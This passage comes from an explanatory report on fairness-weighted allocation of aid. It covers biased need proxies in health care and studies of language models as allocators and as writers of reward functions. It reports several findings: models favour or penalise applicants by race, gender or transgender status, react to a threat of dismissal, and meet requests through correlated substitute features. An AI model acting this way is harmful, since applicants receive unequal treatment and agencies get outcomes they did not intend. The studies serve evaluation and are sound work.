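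Recording errors near zero can also distort the score, as with the implausibly low incomes in the American survey. Random errors don't cancel out, because the allocator looks for the lowest recorded values, and those are more likely to be too low than too high. If true welfare and measurement errors both follow bell curves of the same width, people whose recorded welfare is far below average are, on average, only half as far below it as they appear.

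Errors in estimating benefit can make this worse. Haushofer and colleagues found that ordinary regression selected poorer households than their preferred machine-learning method did, but these households gained much less. The main reason was that the regression had greatly overestimated how much they would gain.

### Appearing worse off

Prioritising worse-off people also gives applicants a reason to understate their welfare. Suppose an optimiser allocates three units one at a time, each to whoever has the lowest reported welfare at that point. The person at 1 gets all three if everyone is honest, but only one if the person at 16 reports 0 and gets the other two.

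The incentive to under-report welfare grows quickly with ε. Someone who reports half their true welfare multiplies their weight by 2^ε, which is 2 at ε = 1, 4 at ε = 2 and almost 2,000 at ε = 10.95. Caseworkers who want help for their own clients have the same incentive when they fill in assessments. An allocator that maximises the total does not need reports of how badly off people are, but applicants can still gain by exaggerating how much the resource would help them.

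Agencies can respond by checking reports or by relying on information that is harder to falsify. Haushofer and colleagues note that claims about outcomes such as consumption are hard to verify. Anti-poverty programmes therefore often use a *proxy means test*, which estimates how poor a household is from characteristics that are easier to observe. This makes lying harder, but which households get priority then depends on how well the proxy estimates poverty.

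### When the measure of need is biased

The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that helped choose patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

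*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that costs also reflect a patient's insurance, access to care and referrals. It adds that the algorithm would have passed a standard check of predictive validity, since costs are easy to measure and the model predicted them well. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

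Stronger individual priority makes this kind of bias worse. Suppose a proxy multiplies the welfare of everyone in group B by five, so that the people at 1 and 9 appear to have 5 and 45. The person at 4 in group A now looks the worst off of the four and gets the next unit at every ε above 0. At ε = 1, that person's weight is 1.25 times the weight of the person who really has 1. At ε = 10, it is more than 9 times as large.

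### Group priority or better measurement?

One proposed safeguard is to add some group priority, so that a disadvantaged group still gets help when the data understate its members' needs. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) offers one way to do this, using alpha-fairness to score each group and then applying it again to the group scores. When ε = 0.5 and groups A and B score 12 and 8, a member of group B gets 22% more weight than an equally badly-off member of group A.

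This safeguard fails if the group scores come from the same biased data. The proxy makes the person at 4 appear worse off than the person at 1 only if it multiplies group B's welfare by more than 4. Group B's mean then appears to be above 20, compared with 10 for group A, so group priority also favours group A.

Group priority can help if the agency has better data on groups than on individuals, such as a survey of a few hundred people in each group. Suppose the survey shows that the true group scores are 8 and 3 at ω = 1. With β = 2, the person who really has 1 but appears to have 5 gets about twice the weight of the person at 4, and so comes first again. But everyone in group B gets the extra weight, including anyone whose need the proxy already measures correctly.

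Better measurement avoids this problem because it corrects the welfare levels themselves. For the health algorithm, it means predicting illness instead of cost. Researchers have since developed ways to check for such errors before building a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one such method, AEquity, which compares possible measures of need and helps to choose the least biased. In a test on the health-cost problem, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, using records from only 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data.

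A 2024 US federal rule partly addresses this problem. It prohibits health care providers and other covered organisations from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or similar traits as inputs, according to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The cost algorithm was biased even though it did not use race as an explicit variable, as *Introducing the Team Card* points out. The general ban could still apply to such a tool, but the duty to identify tools would not. That duty would cover a tool that used race to give priority to a disadvantaged group.

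Organisations had to comply with the search requirement by May 2025. At the time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the government's enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination, after a court struck down only the parts on gender identity.

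An agency should therefore check its measure of need before it raises ε or adds group priority. It can directly assess the needs of a random sample from each group and see whether people with the same score are equally badly off. If they are not, it should replace or correct the measure. Group priority is a reasonable temporary substitute where the law allows it and the agency knows that a group is worse off than its data suggest, but can't yet tell which members are.

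## Can the objective be given to a language model in words?

An agency that finds aversion parameters hard to choose might prefer to state its objective in plain English to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written requests. The model can make the allocations itself or turn the instruction into a formula for an ordinary planner to maximise. In both cases, an instruction such as "be fair" leaves most of the objective for the model to fill in.

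### Language models as allocators

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models released between March and September 2025. Each model played the mayor of a small town, assigning paid tasks to a team of 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were maths problems and research questions. A team member earned a commission for every task it received, even if its answer was wrong. After each assignment, the mayor saw the members' records, the team's return on investment (correct answers divided by computing cost) and the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks per member. The study used 63 of these games, each lasting about 100 rounds.

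The instructions told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but did not set a balance between the two. The overall score is the return on investment multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient:

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the member with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the members with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
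| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 at high effort (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour total output over equality. The models' allocations were unequal, but an allocator that maximised output would have produced far more. Even the most productive model, Hunyuan-TurboS, had a return of 69, little more than half of what the second rule achieved.

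The mayor began with a table of the members' scores on standard tests. Many of the low-ranked models kept following this table even as real results came in, which probably caused part of the inequality. The correlation between a member's initial profile and the number of tasks it received was 0.80 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.

The score also contains a value judgement, since doubling the return makes up for halving equality. It resembles the Gini-based welfare function, but one factor measures the team's output and the other measures how evenly the mayor spread the tasks, so the score does not depend only on the members' welfare.

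Changing the prompt changed the allocations. In a test of ten models, a threat of dismissal for unfairness raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6.3. A promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position had a similar effect, while appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the order "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member" accompanied both the threat and the promise but not the appeals, so it alone might explain the difference.

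Most of the nine models tested allocated resources less equally when the mayor's explanation was limited to one sentence. Hunyuan-TurboS's equality score fell from 0.45 to 0.26. The return rose for only five of the nine, so the models did not simply trade equality for efficiency.

### Do models choose as people do?

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten problems that people had solved in an earlier experiment, and asked for the fairest allocation. In one problem, three people share three objects and 5 units of money. The first person values one object at 45, the second values another at 40, and the third values the last at 45. If each person gets that object and the second also gets all the money, everyone has 45. In the earlier experiment, 55% of participants chose this allocation. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers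 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

The models may have failed to find the equal solution rather than rejected it. When they chose from a list of allocations instead of writing their own, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. When they wrote their own allocations, their explanations often contained logical errors. Telling a model that it cared about reducing inequality helped little. GPT-4o then minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did.

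Choosing the equal allocation can also be a mistake. In one of the five problems, it gives two people 35 each, although another division of the same objects would give them 45 and 65. Picking 35 each is levelling down, and no welfare function in the ε family ranks it above the other division. An agency that asks for the "fairest" allocation may therefore get one that is worse for everybody.

### Do models treat groups alike?

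A model may also favour some groups without being told to. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models from seven companies 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The names on the requests suggested the applicant's race and gender. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side.

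The models also divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests were identical apart from the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. When the applicants' situations also differed, which made the test less obvious, the gap was $121. Lukk rotated names and situations across prompts to separate their effects. Both gaps are small, but an agency that checks for bias only by swapping names would miss most of the larger one.

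The stated cause of an applicant's need mattered roughly ten times as much as race or gender. Models gave less to people whose hardship seemed to be their own fault, such as someone who lost a job through drinking, than to people who had been laid off. This is a judgement about responsibility, similar to the one in the theory of equality of opportunity. Lukk notes that people's attitudes to welfare follow the same pattern, and leaves open whether models should follow it too.

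*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a smaller test in which GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Llama-3-70B showed bias for or against transgender people when deciding which of two people should get an appointment.

### Turning a request into a reward function

In the second approach, the language model writes a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planner uses those values to choose who gets help. SAHELI's planner, for example, counts every week in which a mother listens as 1. If a week counts for more when the mother is older, the planner will give more calls to older mothers.

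Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tested this in a simulation based on ARMMAN's data. Their system works in a loop:

1. A person types a request, and the language model (Gemini Pro) writes two candidate reward functions as computer code.
2. A planner learns an allocation policy for each candidate, and a simulation shows how listening is distributed by age, income and education.
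3. The language model reads these results and picks the candidate that best fits the request.
4. The chosen candidate goes into the prompt for another round.

For each of 16 requests, the researchers wrote a reward function that expressed the request's meaning and used it to score the policies, with 0 for random calls and 1 for a planner trained directly on that function. The system averaged 0.92, compared with 0.85 without the feedback from simulations and 0.57 for a planner that gave all mothers equal weight.

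A high score doesn't show that the model understood the request. For a request to favour women who do not own their phone, the model's functions included on average only 17% of the characteristics in the researchers' version, yet the policies scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may find other characteristics that correlate with the intended ones. These substitutes could stop working in a region where that correlation doesn't hold.

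The word "slightly" in the request to "slightly focus on the oldest" mothers can be read in very different ways. In the researchers' function, a week of listening was worth 2.1 for a mother in the oldest age bracket and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of the model's functions used 1.2 and 1. Suppose a call would add 0.3 weeks of listening for an older mother and 0.4 for a younger one. Under the researchers' function, the call goes to the older mother (0.63 against 0.04), and under the model's, it goes to the younger one (0.40 against 0.36). The model's reading seems closer to what most people mean by "slightly".

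Later studies train language models specifically for this task. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) fine-tunes a model to translate public-health priorities into rewards, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests another training method on simulated ARMMAN calls. Better training can help a model match the examples it is given more closely, but the people who provide those examples still have to decide what "slightly" means.

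### When a request names several groups

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, studied requests to favour two groups at once, such as older mothers and mothers with low incomes. They simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, using ARMMAN's data on the mothers but mostly invented figures for the effect of a call. When the language model chose among candidate reward functions, it sometimes picked one that strongly favoured one group, or one that was worse for both groups than another candidate. On average, the less favoured group ended up 5.3% worse off than if nobody had asked for priority.

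The proposed solution takes the final choice away from the language model. The model still writes 20 candidates, but a separate program simulates each one and scores how well it serves each part of the request. The user chooses a welfare function (the total, Nash welfare or maximin), which combines the scores to select the winner. When the total was used, the less favoured group gained 2.2%, and the two groups' gains added up to 21.5%, compared with 6.2% when the language model chose.

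Maximin did no better for the less favoured group, which gained 2.1%, and the two gains added up to only 11.5%. One likely reason is that the groups were defined inconsistently. The program scored each part of the request with a reward function the language model wrote, while the researchers measured success only for the most extreme bracket, such as the very lowest incomes. When they counted the two most extreme brackets, maximin did better, with a gain of 0.3% against a loss of 1.2%.

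The scores also measure each group's percentage gain without accounting for how well off it is. Maximin therefore favors similar percentage gains for both groups, even if one already listens twice as much as the other. Percentage changes can be negative, and two losses multiply to a positive number, so a designer who uses Nash welfare has to rescale the scores first.

Favouring one group can take calls away from groups not named in the request. In one simulation, a request to favour low-income mothers reduced listening among highly educated mothers. Verma and colleagues tried two remedies: asking the language model in words to avoid such shifts, and including the shifts in the separate program's score.

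| Who chooses the reward function | Total gain for the named groups | Shift across other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Separate program, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Separate program, with shifts in the score | 15.4% | 0.10 |

The request in the prompt barely reduced the shifts, and it eliminated the gain for the groups that the agency wanted to help. Using a separate program to score the shifts worked much better, though the comparison is somewhat biased in the program's favour, because it selected candidates using the same measure of shift that the researchers used to judge them. The pattern was similar for total listening, which fell by 6.2% when the language model considered only the priorities, by 5.7% when the prompt also asked it to maximise the total, and by 3.9%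 when the separate program scored the total.

### What the words leave open

An instruction to "favour the worse off" doesn't specify whether the next unit should go to the person at 4 in group A or the person at 9 in group B.

Adding "favour group B slightly" specifies which group to favour but not how strongly. If only the groups' means matter, a ratio of 1.2 to 1 between the groups' weights implies a β of about 0.26, while the researchers' ratio of 21 to 1 implies about 4.4. These two readings of "slightly" span almost the whole range of β a designer might consider.

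Both versions of the reward for older mothers also give a fixed bonus, so the planner would keep favouring older mothers even if they already listened more than everyone else. The between-group prioritarian function instead reduces a group's extra weight as the group catches up.

The model also has to define the group. In one run, its candidate reward functions counted the top two or three of five age brackets as "oldest", whereas the researchers meant only women aged 51 to 60. And someone has to choose how to measure welfare. All of these reward functions count weeks of listening, so even a perfect translation of "help the mothers most at risk" might not direct calls to the mothers whose health is in most danger.

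A system could ask about these points instead of guessing. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model a system that asks users about some of their preferences and infers the rest. Each question counts as a loss to the user equal to one wrong guess. Suppose a task has ten details, 80% of users are of one type, and 20% are of the opposite type. Each user's preference on a detail matches their type with 90% probability. If the system asks nothing, it gets nine details right for a typical majority user but only one for a typical minority user, an average of 7.4. If it asks about one detail first, users of both types can expect the equivalent of about 7.4 correct details, after subtracting one for the question. The average hardly changes, but the gap between the types disappears. Park and colleagues find that putting more weight on avoiding inequality generally favours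 asking more questions.

### Testing which function a model follows

An agency can estimate a model's aversion parameters from its choices, as surveys do with people. It could start with two people in group A, one at 4 and one at 16, so that group priority plays no role. The model chooses between giving 0.1 units to the person at 4 and giving a larger amount to the person at 16. The agency raises the amount offered to the person at 16 until the model switches to that person. A model that maximizes the total switches as soon as the amount exceeds 0.1. A model with ω = 1 switches at 0.4, and one with ω = 2 switches at about 1.7.

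The next step is to compare people in different groups. The model can give either 0.1 units to the person at 9 in group B or some amount to the person at 4 in group A. If ω = 1 and the model gives groups no priority, it should choose the person at 4 once that amount exceeds 0.044. If β = 2, the amount must exceed 0.12.

Testing which objective a model follows requires choices on which the candidate functions disagree. In the problem where the equal allocation gives 35 each, the total and Nash welfare are both higher for 80 and 40 than for 45 and 65, and 45 and 65 becomes the better choice only when ε exceeds about 2.1. A model that picks 80 and 40 could therefore be following either the total or Nash welfare.

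The agency should repeat the test with the options in a different order, with other names, and with realistic case descriptions that make the test hard to recognise. It should also ask the model to write allocations, not just choose from a list, because Hosseini and Khanna found very different results for the two. If the switching points vary a lot across these tests, no single welfare function describes the model's behaviour, and the agency should use the model only to propose options.

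A reward function is easier to check because the agency can read the code and see the weights. The agency should still simulate the calls the function would produce before using it, then repeat the simulation with the favoured group already ahead. If that group keeps its priority, the code gives it a fixed bonus, and the agency has to decide whether it intended that.
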